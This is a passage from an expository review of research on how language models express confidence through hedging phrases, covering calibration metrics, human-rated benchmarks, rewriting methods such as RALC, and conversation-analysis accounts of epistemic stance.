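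The real models showed the same dependence on difficulty. Across datasets, the correlation between a phrase's marker confidence and the model's overall accuracy averaged about 0.76, so marker confidence largely reflects how hard the dataset is.

The two phrases in the example kept their order across datasets, but the real models' phrases mostly didn't. Liu and colleagues ranked the phrases by marker confidence in each dataset and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was only 0.21. If a model's legal answers are right more often with "likely" than with "probably", we can infer little about which phrase will be more accurate on its medical answers.

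Chance explains some of this disorder. The rankings include any phrase with at least ten uses, and the team estimates that the accuracy of a phrase with ten uses is uncertain by about 23%. But when they raised the minimum to 100 uses, the average rank correlation was still 0.21, so rare phrases can't be the main cause. The higher minimum did shrink the differences between phrases, from a standard deviation of 20% of the phrases' average value to 12%, which suggests that some of the variety in the original results was noise.

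Difficulty can change the order even within one subject. Between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the much harder MATH-500, the rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral. Both are higher than the models' averages across all subjects, but still low.

Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for having almost no phrases that indicate very low accuracy. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset included a phrase whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. That standard seems too strict for these questions. Three of the seven datasets consist of yes-or-no questions, and a model that gives "yes" a 10% chance should answer "no". With four options, the model's best guess always has at least a 25% chance by its own estimate. A good set of phrases for such questions would mostly cover the range from chance accuracy to near certainty.

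More accurate models used phrases more consistently. Across the seven models, average accuracy correlated at −0.88 with how much a phrase's value varied between datasets and at 0.75 with the stability of the rankings. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern gives some reason to expect better results from newer systems.

### Marker internal confidence

Liu and Cohan (a different Liu) tested newer systems in 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replaced accuracy with internal confidence and defined the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a phrase as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it:

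MIC = (1 ÷ S) × Σ conf(s)

Here S is the number of sentences with the phrase, and conf(s) is the sampling agreement for sentence s, based on 20 further answers to the same question. An answer that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence counts as half. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with agreement of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the MIC of "probably" is 0.70.

Because a model can be consistently wrong, a phrase can have a high MIC and a low marker confidence. A stable MIC would show only that the phrase reliably signals the model's own certainty.

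The study covered 13 models and 11 datasets, whose tasks range from questions about obscure people to science exams and spotting false answers. The prompt asked for a short answer that hedged precisely, with at most one phrase per sentence. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it as low as possible. They then summarised each model with seven measures:

| Measure | Lowest of the 13 models | Highest |
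|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting confidence from a phrase's MIC, same dataset | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| The same error, with the MIC from a different dataset | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Variation in one phrase's MIC between datasets, relative to its average | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Variation between phrases within a dataset, relative to their average | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation of phrases between datasets | 0.32 | 0.90 |
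| Correlation of MIC with accuracy across datasets | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of MIC with faithfulness when phrases have their human meanings | −0.66 | 0.68 |

Averaged over the 13 models, the error was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. These figures aren't comparable with the ECEs for marker confidence, because they measure the error for each sentence separately. For example, if half the sentences with "likely" have an internal confidence of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the MIC is 0.7, which matches the average, but the error for each sentence is 0.2.

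Larger models tended to have lower errors, with exceptions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in the family, both had an error of 0.26 across datasets, while GPT-5 Mini had a lower error of 0.19.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets, at 0.12. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had the smallest variation between phrases, at 0.08. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29 for this measure, which leaves out both of these models and GPT-5.) When all of a model's phrases have almost the same value, that value is easy to carry over to a new dataset, but a reader learns little from the model's choice of phrase.

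Most of the other models also kept their phrases in a fairly narrow band, even though their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan found that, within this band, larger models' phrases tended to form several clusters, while smaller models' phrases mostly gathered around a single value. The larger models may therefore distinguish a few coarse levels of confidence, even if they don't give each phrase its own meaning.

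The values for Qwen3-32B show how much more the dataset can matter than the phrase. PopQA and SimpleQA ask for facts that are often obscure, HaluEval asks whether a given answer contains a false claim, and SciQ consists of science exam questions:

| Phrase | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
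| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model's "possibly" on a science question goes with far more confidence than its "probably" on a question about an obscure fact. Within each dataset, "probably" and "likely" are nearly interchangeable, and "possibly" goes with less confidence than either. The model therefore follows a rough order, but no single confidence value for "possibly" would fit both HaluEval and SciQ.

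Liu and Cohan also tried a different prompt on four models, telling them that they had "high metacognitive sensitivity" and good awareness of their own confidence. Earlier research had found that such prompts bring phrases closer to their human meanings. In this test, the differences between phrases shrank by 29% to 55% in all four models, and the error within a dataset rose slightly. A prompt that helps by the first view's standard can therefore make a model look worse by the second's.

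### The unmarked assertion and the ranking of phrases

The rank correlations in the two studies seem to conflict. Marker confidence gave an average of 0.21, while eleven of the thirteen models in the MIC study scored 0.68 or higher. Much of the high figure depends on the unmarked assertion, which both studies count as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan removed unmarked assertions and ranked only the actual phrases, the correlation fell for eleven models:

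| Model | With unmarked assertions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Llama 3.3 70B was one of the two exceptions. The other, Qwen3-1.7B, barely changed. The average over all thirteen models fell from 0.73 to 0.39.

A small example shows how one item can have such an effect. Suppose a model's phrases rank "probably", "likely", "might", "possibly" on one dataset and "likely", "possibly", "probably", "might" on another. The rank correlation is 0. If we add unmarked assertions at the top of both lists, it rises to 0.5, although the order of the four phrases in each list has not changed. For most of these models, it is mainly the difference between hedging and not hedging that stays stable.

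Unmarked assertions don't explain the whole gap between the studies, because the marker confidence rankings included them too. They may have been rarer in those rankings, since the prompt asked for a phrase in every answer, while the MIC prompt set only a maximum. The studies also ranked phrases against different targets, and a model may be more consistent about its own certainty than about its accuracy. Liu and colleagues averaged their correlations with the ordinary mean, whereas Liu and Cohan used Ronald Fisher's method, which gives more weight to very high correlations. For correlations of 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.50 and Fisher's is 0.74.

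If the reliable signal is whether a model hedges at all, that signal's usefulness depends on how often models hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions without telling them to express doubt. Each question appeared once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the rest.

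On the second view, a hedge from these models therefore means the answer has a 36% chance of being right, and no hedge means about 60%. Despite this substantial difference, the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, about 70% of the time either both are hedged or neither is, so we can't use hedging to tell which is right. The AUROC was 0.56. Sadi and colleagues counted some weak hedges, such as "likely", as unhedged, so a finer classification might separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

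### Readers without the table

The most serious objection to the second view is that a phrase defined by a model's record doesn't help readers who don't know that record. If "perhaps" means 95% in one model's answers, users who read it in the ordinary way will distrust answers they could have relied on. They would have to set aside the ordinary meaning and perhaps learn a new one for every model they use.

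Regular users might learn a model's habits, much as people learn that a colleague says "I think" even when sure. But they would need to find out which answers were right. Liu and colleagues estimate that the accuracy attached to a phrase is still uncertain by about 10% after 50 checked answers and 5% after 200. A user would need that many checked answers for each phrase and each type of question, and most people can't check the answers.

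Liu and colleagues reply that if a model uses its phrases consistently, others can learn what they mean and adjust them to match what people expect. For example, a program could replace the model's "perhaps" with "almost certainly" before the answer reaches the user. The program would rely on the second view to determine how often the model is right when it says "perhaps", and on the first view to choose a phrase that readers take to mean that level of accuracy.

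This is a good answer in principle, and developers could use marker confidence to see whether there is anything to translate. But a chatbot gets questions on every subject, so the program would have to work out which table of values applies. Using a table from the wrong dataset gave an average error of 17.73%, slightly worse than the models' stated numbers, which require no table. The translation would also show how little the phrases differ. On SciQ, the six phrases that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B have MICs between 0.86 and 0.99, so nearly all would become "highly likely" or "almost certain". Those values reflect internal confidence, so a developer would still have to check them against actual accuracy.

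Each new version of a model may also need a new table. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) studied medical models before and after distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Hedging in their written reasoning barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42 on the paper's measure, and hedges still marked the less reliable claims within each piece of reasoning. But factual errors in the reasoning became much more common, even as the final answers became more accurate. A table made before distillation would still have ranked the claims usefully, but it would have overstated their reliability.

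To keep the language simple, both studies of phrase values asked for short answers with no more than one phrase in each answer or sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sentence structure can also affect how much confidence an answer expresses. Even in short answers, a procedure that extracts words from their sentences can misclassify a frequency word as a confidence phrase. GPT-5 wrote "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton", and Liu and Cohan's procedure counted "often" as a confidence phrase with a MIC of 0.89, although the sampling agreement for that sentence was only 0.25. "Often" describes how frequently oceans are hostile and need not express any doubt about the claim.

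## Third view: the whole statement must be scored, not the phrase

Supporters of the third view score the whole statement by how sure it sounds to a reader. Scoring each phrase separately can't show how sure someone sounds when they say "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra, though it might be Sydney".

Their argument is stronger because the confidence a sentence expresses also depends on its grammar. "I don't doubt it's Canberra" includes the word "doubt" but is a strong claim. "It's either Canberra or Sydney" has no confidence phrase, but nobody would read it as full confidence in Canberra. A program that looks words up in a list will misjudge both sentences, while a score based on people's readings handles them easily. Such a score also avoids extracting phrases, the step at which Liu and Cohan's procedure misclassified "often" as a confidence phrase.

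Scoring whole statements requires someone to read each one. Researchers can't pay people to rate everything a chatbot writes, so they train or prompt a model to predict the ratings. How well the third view works in practice depends mostly on the accuracy of these predictions.

### Scoring assertiveness

Ghafouri and colleagues trained a model to rate assertiveness in place of human readers, using 800 texts drawn equally from five sources: persuasive arguments by people and language models, comments on a Canadian newspaper's website, posts from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds, a Llama model's verdicts on political claims, and sentences about scientific findings. Fourteen coders rated the texts' assertiveness from 0 to 10. Each coder's ratings had a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.81 with the average, so people given the same instructions still disagreed a good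 deal.

On a test set drawn from all five sources, a fine-tuned GPT-4o had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. In a harder test, models trained on four sources had to score texts from the fifth. GPT-4o's error averaged 1.08, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, which the team added later, averaged 0.87. These errors are standardised, and under the usual standardisation a program that gave every text the average score would have an error of 1. GPT-4o therefore did no better than that on unfamiliar kinds of text, and Llama did only a little better. This is a weakness in a method whose main attraction is that it should work on any text.

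The team also compared GPT-4o's scores with ratings from 467 people in the United States. Participants read explanations of why a political claim was true or false, either in the original form or as rewritten by GPT-4o to be more or less assertive. Across all the explanations, the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings was 0.59. It was 0.40 among the originals, 0.37 among the more assertive versions and only 0.05 among the less assertive ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from telling the three versions apart, which is easier than ranking explanations within a single version.

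Some scores look plainly wrong. One explanation states that Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" negotiating down the national debt and ends by insisting that he did, but its assertiveness score is 0.

Assertiveness is also different from perceived confidence. A text can firmly assert that the evidence is insufficient, and an assertiveness score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. Researchers can check whether assertiveness rises with other measures of confidence. On political claims, for example, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.3 between assertiveness and the model's own stated confidence, after recalibration. But calculating an ECE requires a score that readers would accept as a probability.

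### From sentences to probabilities

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings on a scale closer to probability. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 questions with the correct answers. Each model wrote 50 sentences per question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to outright refusal. The team drew 10,000 of these 40,000 sentences at random, and five online workers rated how confident each one sounded on a scale from 0 to 100.

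The sentences vary much more than the phrases in the surveys. In a sample of the ratings, "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853" averaged 90, "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586" averaged 70, and "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height" averaged 62. An assertion about where two people first met, with no confidence phrase, averaged 78.

The instructions gave workers scored examples, with "There's no doubt" at 100, "I believe" at 60, "it might have been" at 30 and a refusal at 0. The results therefore partly reflect how well workers applied this scale, not just their spontaneous judgments.

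The team then filtered the 50,000 ratings. Some workers had given refusals 100 instead of 0, so the researchers first identified the workers who always gave refusals 0. They used this group's ratings to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each of the five levels. They then discarded every rating, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level, which left 12,762 ratings. The benchmark consists of the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and each sentence's average rating is its correct score.

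This filter removed disagreement among readers along with careless answers. If all the ratings had followed a bell curve with the reference group's spread, about two-thirds would have passed, but only a quarter did. Nobody knows how many of the rejected ratings came from careful people who read the sentence differently. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

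The filter also favoured sentences that conveyed the intended level of confidence. The five levels were the ones the writing models had been told to express, so if the prompt asked for moderate confidence and readers found the sentence weak, the filter was likely to drop their ratings. The remaining sentences are mostly ones that readers rated at the intended level.

The team used the ratings to train a mapper, a small language model that takes a sentence and returns a score. The training sentences had too few surviving ratings for the benchmark. The mapper's mean squared error on the benchmark was 50.68, compared with 183 to 385 for GPT models prompted to judge the sentences. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 7 points for the mapper and 14 to 20 points for the prompted judges. The mapper also scored a whole set of test answers in about a second at almost no cost, while the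 most expensive GPT-5 judge took over ten minutes and cost about $3.

Part of the mapper's advantage comes from being trained on data from the same workers, instructions and filter that produced the benchmark. The judges had to infer the scale, and one of the two judging prompts assigned refusals a score of 100%, the opposite of the workers' rule. Only 11 of the 1,622 sentences express complete uncertainty, but errors of 100 points on all of them would add about 68 to the mean squared error.

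Another concern is that about 61% of the benchmark's sentences express moderate confidence and only 4% express high confidence. Models given no special instructions mostly write unmarked assertions, which belong to the high-confidence group, so the benchmark has few examples of the sentences the mapper will process most often.

### Words against numbers

With the mapper, Tao and colleagues could compare wording with other signals of accuracy. They asked for one-sentence answers under a plain prompt, and again with an instruction to hedge precisely when uncertain. In a separate run, the models stated a numerical confidence. For most models the team also measured how far repeated answers agreed in meaning, a close relative of sampling agreement. The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC on the factual questions in SimpleQA:

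| Model | Wording, plain prompt | Wording, told to hedge | Stated number | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.26 / 0.73 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.84 | 0.37 / 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.82 |
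| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.68 |

Under the plain prompt, most models' wording was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The instruction to hedge improved both scores for all nine models, though barely for GPT-5. (GPT-5 had its reasoning set to the minimum here. At its default setting, which added about 1,000 tokens per question, its wording improved substantially.)

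Hedged wording had a lower ECE than stated numbers for six of the nine models. Numbers had a higher AUROC for five models, wording had a higher AUROC for three, and the two tied for GPT-5 Mini. On two easier sets of questions, GPT-5 Mini and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern, with wording better calibrated and numbers better at discrimination. One likely reason for the lower ECE is that hedging lowers a model's average expressed confidence, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if it hedges wrong answers no more than right ones.

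Sampling was the best signal on average across the study. On SimpleQA, it beat both hedged wording and numbers on ECE for four of the seven models that have sampling figures, and on AUROC for a partly different set of four.

The AUROC figures also depend on the team's choice to count refusals as answers with zero confidence. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, refuses 40, gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and never hedges. Every right answer ranks above every refusal and ties with every wrong answer, so the AUROC is (800 + 400) ÷ 1,600, or 0.75. Only the refusals raise the score above 0.5, because the wording of the answers doesn't distinguish right from wrong. This may be why GPT-5 Mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA under the plain prompt but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, an easier set on which it probably refused less often.

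Since users don't normally ask a chatbot to hedge, Tao and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-8B to do it unprompted. They measured how often its repeated answers to each of 200 questions agreed, then trained it on sentences that expressed the matching level of confidence. On NQ-Open with the plain prompt, the ECE of its wording fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73, slightly better than sampling on the original model. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, the ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 and the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Telling the original model to hedge gave better results there, with an ECE of 0.72 and an AUROC of 0.66.

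### Eighty models and a different ranking

An earlier study led by the same researcher had results more favourable to wording. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Averaged over all the models, wording beat both stated numbers and token probabilities by roughly 10% on ECE and on AUROC.

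The average hides a large difference between weak and strong models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, wording | AUROC, number | AUROC, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.175 | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.263 | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.601 | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.740 | 0.759 |
| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
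| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.846 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

For the weakest models, wording is a much better signal than numbers. For the strongest, the two signals are about equal, or numbers are slightly better. The researchers attribute much of the weak models' high AUROC to small models often failing to follow the instructions. The judge gave their garbled responses low confidence, and those responses were usually wrong. The judge was detecting incompetence, which is useful to know about but isn't the same as a model expressing doubt.

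The two studies also collected their answers differently. The 80-model study used one prompt that asked for a step-by-step explanation, an answer letter and a number, and told the model to hedge if uncertain. All its wording results correspond to the "told to hedge" condition in the later study, so they don't show the poor results of a plain prompt. Writing a number may have influenced how the model worded its explanation, or the wording may have influenced the number. The team dropped an average of 17% of responses because extraction failed, and the weakest models lost the most.

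The scoring differed too. Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 79% of these questions correctly, was given each question and explanation and rated how certain the writer was. Belem and colleagues found that language models tend to rate false statements as less confident than true ones. If Maverick detected faulty reasoning and lowered its rating of the writer's certainty as a result, wording would seem to predict accuracy better than it did. The team's check of Maverick's ratings couldn't reveal this bias, because it used statements whose truth nobody could know, such as whether a colleague's boss owns a blue car. The later study's mapper is a much smaller model trained only on how sentences sound, so it is probably less affected.

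The researchers left sampling out of the main comparison because of its cost, but they tested it on Qwen3 models. On the 32-billion-parameter version, sampling had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.22 and 0.71 for wording. Wording had the higher AUROC only on the smallest versions, where garbled responses were most common. This agrees with the later study. For capable models, hedged wording seems to be roughly as good a signal as a stated number, and repeated sampling is better than either if the cost is acceptable.

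The results from the 80 models are also further evidence that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities. When confidence was judged from wording, a model's ECE was almost uncorrelated with its AUROC. On average, wording separated right answers from wrong ones more than 10% better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology.

### Rewriting the statement

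If whole statements are scored, a method can correct them without first assigning each phrase a value. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built RALC, which rewrites an answer until its perceived confidence matches the chance that it is right. Like Wang and colleagues, they use Beta distributions, but for statements instead of phrases. Each distribution's mean is the average perceived confidence, and its concentration, α + β, is higher when readers agree more closely.

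The method first has three small language models read the answer and rate its confidence, three times each, and fits a Beta distribution to the nine ratings. Suppose the result is Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.8 and a concentration of 10.

The next step corrects the mean by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past answers so that the corrected values match how often those answers were right:

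new mean = σ(w × ln(mean ÷ (1 − mean)) + b)

Here w and b are fitted, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. If the model has been overconfident, the fit might give w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which would change a mean of 0.8 to 0.55. The concentration stays at 10 because the data don't show how much readers ought to agree, so the target is Beta(5.5, 4.5).

RALC then searches a list of hedges for ones that match the target. Each hedge on the list has a Beta distribution, based on the same three models' ratings of sentences such as "The neighbour is home" with the hedge added. RALC picks the 30 hedges whose means are closest to the target's, and from these the five whose full distributions are most similar to it. Another language model rewrites the answer using these five as a guide, and the same three models rate the new version.

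The starting signal can be token probabilities or agreement among 20 repeated answers instead of the answer's wording. If 16 of the 20 have the same meaning, for example, the starting distribution is Beta(16,4).

### Faithfulness Divergence

Yeh and colleagues also proposed a new score for single answers, Faithfulness Divergence (FD). It treats the readers' distribution as a belief and measures how much that belief has to change once the truth is known. A right answer adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by the concentration:

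FD = (α + β) × KL(updated belief ‖ original belief)

For whole-number values of α and β, the KL divergence reduces to a short sum. If a Beta(8,2) answer is wrong, the belief moves to Beta(8,3):

FD = 10 × [ln(10 ÷ 2) − (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/10)] = 10 × 0.180 = 1.80

If the answer is right, the belief moves to Beta(9,2):

FD = 10 × [ln(10 ÷ 8) − (1/9 + 1/10)] = 10 × 0.012 = 0.12

A wrong answer that sounded 80% certain is thus penalized 15 times as heavily as a right one. Multiplying the divergence by the concentration is meant to increase the penalty for an error when readers agreed that the answer sounded confident. For a wrong answer, the divergence alone is larger for Beta(4,1) than for Beta(8,2), 0.33 against 0.18, even though Beta(4,1) has the same mean and is looser. Multiplying by the concentration narrowly reverses the order, giving an FD of 1.63 for Beta(4,1) and 1.80 for Beta(8,2).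 Even the very tight Beta(80,20) has an FD of only 1.98, so the score depends mostly on the mean.

Despite its name, FD compares the wording with whether the answer is right, not with the model's internal confidence. The model that is consistently certain of Sydney would therefore have a high FD even though its wording is perfectly faithful to that confidence.

FD also favours understatement. If a model is right 80% of the time and readers interpret every answer as Beta(8,2), its average FD is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 1.80, or 0.46. If they interpreted every answer as Beta(7,3), underestimating its accuracy by ten percentage points, the average would fall to 0.38. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that FD isn't a proper scoring rule (one that gives the best average score when the stated probability is the true one), and they advise using it alongside calibration measures.

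### What the rewriting achieved

The team tested RALC on five open models and three sets of questions: MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension. They fitted the correction on 30% of each set and tested it on the rest. Agreement among repeated answers was the best starting signal. With it, the averages over the five models were as follows, using the version of the ECE for distributions:

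| Questions | Fall in FD | Fall in ECE | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC when told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 66% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The large falls in FD are less impressive than they look. If readers' confidence in every answer followed Beta(5,5), which is centred on 50%, the FD would be about 0.48 whether the answers were right or wrong. After rewriting, the FD was between 0.46 and 0.56 for every model on every set of questions, so a program that made every answer sound 50% likely to be right could have scored about as well. RALC's AUROC was higher than the 0.5 such a program would get, but the gains in discrimination were modest.

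Those gains came from the repeated answers. When RALC started from the original wording alone, the AUROC hardly changed, and on SQuAD 2.0 it was 0.49 after rewriting. Platt scaling shifts all the confidence values along one curve, so it can't identify which of two equally confident answers is wrong.

The two error measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. For gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, the ECE fell with every starting signal, but the FD rose from 0.58 to 1.12 when RALC started from wording and to 1.33 when it started from token probabilities. The FD fell only slightly, to 0.56, when RALC started from repeated answers.

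A correction fitted on one set of questions usually helped on the others too, whereas phrase values transferred poorly between datasets. The correction seems to have transferred because the models were overconfident on all three sets, so their confidence needed lowering on each. A set on which they were underconfident would be a harder test.

The main weakness is that no people read the rewritten answers. The same three models rated the original answers, supplied the values for the list of hedges and rated the rewritten answers. The rank correlation between the target confidence and the models' confidence ratings after rewriting was above 0.9, but this partly reflects the models' consistency with their own earlier ratings.

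Yeh and colleagues tested the three models on the benchmark of 1,622 rated sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The test wasn't fully independent, because the models' instructions included human ratings from the same project. It also covered only average perceived confidence. The benchmark's filter had removed most of the disagreement among people, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether disagreement among the three models resembles disagreement among readers. No human evidence therefore supports the concentration, which RALC preserves and FD uses as a weight.

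Even a perfect substitute reader would have only part of the context that a person in a conversation has, because all these methods score one text at a time, sometimes with the question that prompted it. "I think it's Canberra" would get the same score as a first answer and as a reply to a user who has just written "Are you sure? I grew up in Sydney and I always thought it was the capital." In the second case the model is standing by its answer although the user claims to know better, so a reader who had followed the exchange might well hear more confidence in the same words.

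## Fourth view: certainty is worked out between speakers

On the fourth view, people use confidence phrases to claim or disclaim knowledge in front of someone else. How sure they sound depends on what the other person has just said and on what each of them can be expected to know.

This view comes mostly from conversation analysis, a field that studies recordings of ordinary talk. Its evidence consists of close readings of short transcripts, which are useful for showing how speakers can use a phrase but give little evidence of how often they use it that way.

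### Stance and status

In 2007 the linguist John Du Bois described a "stance triangle" whose corners are two speakers and the thing they are talking about. Du Bois and Kärkkäinen (2012), in *Taking a stance on emotion*, treat a stance as one act with three parts, in which speakers evaluate something, position themselves and align with each other. Alignment is a matter of degree, and speakers adjust the gap between their stances as they talk, often leaving its size vague.

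A confidence phrase expresses how likely the speaker thinks a claim is, how much they claim to know, and how far they agree with the listener. Someone who says "It's probably Canberra" to a friend who has just said Sydney rates Canberra as likely, admits to less than full knowledge, and disagrees less sharply than someone who says "It's Canberra." Calibration scores assess only the likelihood rating.

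Heritage (2026), in *Epistemic Stance*, defines epistemic stance as the claim to knowledge or ignorance that a person displays relative to others. Speakers display knowledge by asserting and ignorance by asking, with many degrees in between. In one of his examples, a bystander reports a traffic accident to the American emergency number, and the operator checks that nobody is hurt. The caller first says that the people involved aren't injured, then that they don't look injured, then that they say they're fine. Within seconds he has moved from a flat statement to what he can see and then to what he has heard. He has learned nothing new about the accident in that time, but has limited his claim to what a bystander can know.

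Conversation analysts call this second element epistemic status, meaning what people take a speaker to know, or to have a right to know, relative to the other speaker. For example, a patient's friend may know the diagnosis, but the patient has the better right to announce it. People expect stance to match status and may hold a speaker to account when it doesn't.

Heritage (2012), in *Epistemics in action*, argued that when a sentence's grammar conflicts with the speaker's status, status decides what the sentence does. "You're married" has the form of a statement, but a doctor who says it to a new patient is asking. Jack Sidnell, another conversation analyst, gives the example of a phone call between someone who has just woken up indoors and a friend in the park. "It's raining" is probably a question if the person indoors says it, and probably news if the friend does. An online encyclopedia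 of the field, emcawiki, suggests that status helps listeners recognise questions early, since intonation is an unreliable guide. A chatbot reading typed messages has no intonation to go by.

A question can also be a challenge. In one recorded phone call, Debbie accuses her friend Shelley of dropping her girlfriends for men, and Shelley asks when else she has ever done that. Heritage reads this as a challenge rather than a request for information, because Shelley knows her own history best. Similarly, according to emcawiki's *Epistemic Status*, how much each speaker knows relative to the other helps determine whether a person who repeats a statement back seems to be checking it or disputing it.

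Lindwall, Lymer and Ivarsson (2016), in *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions*, object that Heritage's examples never show status having an effect apart from the surrounding talk. In one example, a doctor taking a medical history says "You're divorced currently" after the patient has said she isn't married. The patient can recognise this as another question without considering who knows more. For Shelley's call, they use a longer transcript to defend the opposite reading. Debbie had accused Shelley of a general habit, so Shelley could really have been asking for other instances. They also complain that the theory gives analysts no clear method for establishing who knows what.

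These are strong objections to the claim that status is always fundamental, but both sides accept that the words of a sentence don't determine what the speaker is doing with it. The objections also matter for scoring, because the preceding turns are on record, while an analyst usually has to infer status.

The asker's response to an answer can also show why they asked. Heritage imagines someone who asks the time and is told "Three fifteen". Replying "Oh thank you" shows that they wanted to know, while "That's right. Well done!" shows that they were testing the other person. Benchmark questions are always tests of this kind, whereas most people who question a chatbot want the answer.

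### Knowing, unknowing and believing

Andrzej Zuczkowski and colleagues at the University of Macerata sort speakers' stances into knowing, believing and unknowing positions. A speaker who knows is certain ("It's on Tuesday"), and one who believes is uncertain ("It may be on Tuesday"). A speaker in the unknowing position ("I don't know when it is") is neither, because they have made no claim to be certain or uncertain about. A question can come from the unknowing position ("When is it?") or the believing position ("It's on Tuesday, isn't it?").

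The third position is a problem for scores that put "I don't know" at the bottom of a confidence scale, as Tao and colleagues did. In the Macerata model, a refusal has no place on that scale, so researchers should report the share of refusals separately. This would also stop refusals from raising a model's AUROC when the wording of its answers doesn't help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. Replies that deny knowing the answer and then give one, like those of Mielke and colleagues' chatbot, would still be hard to classify.

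### "I think" and politeness

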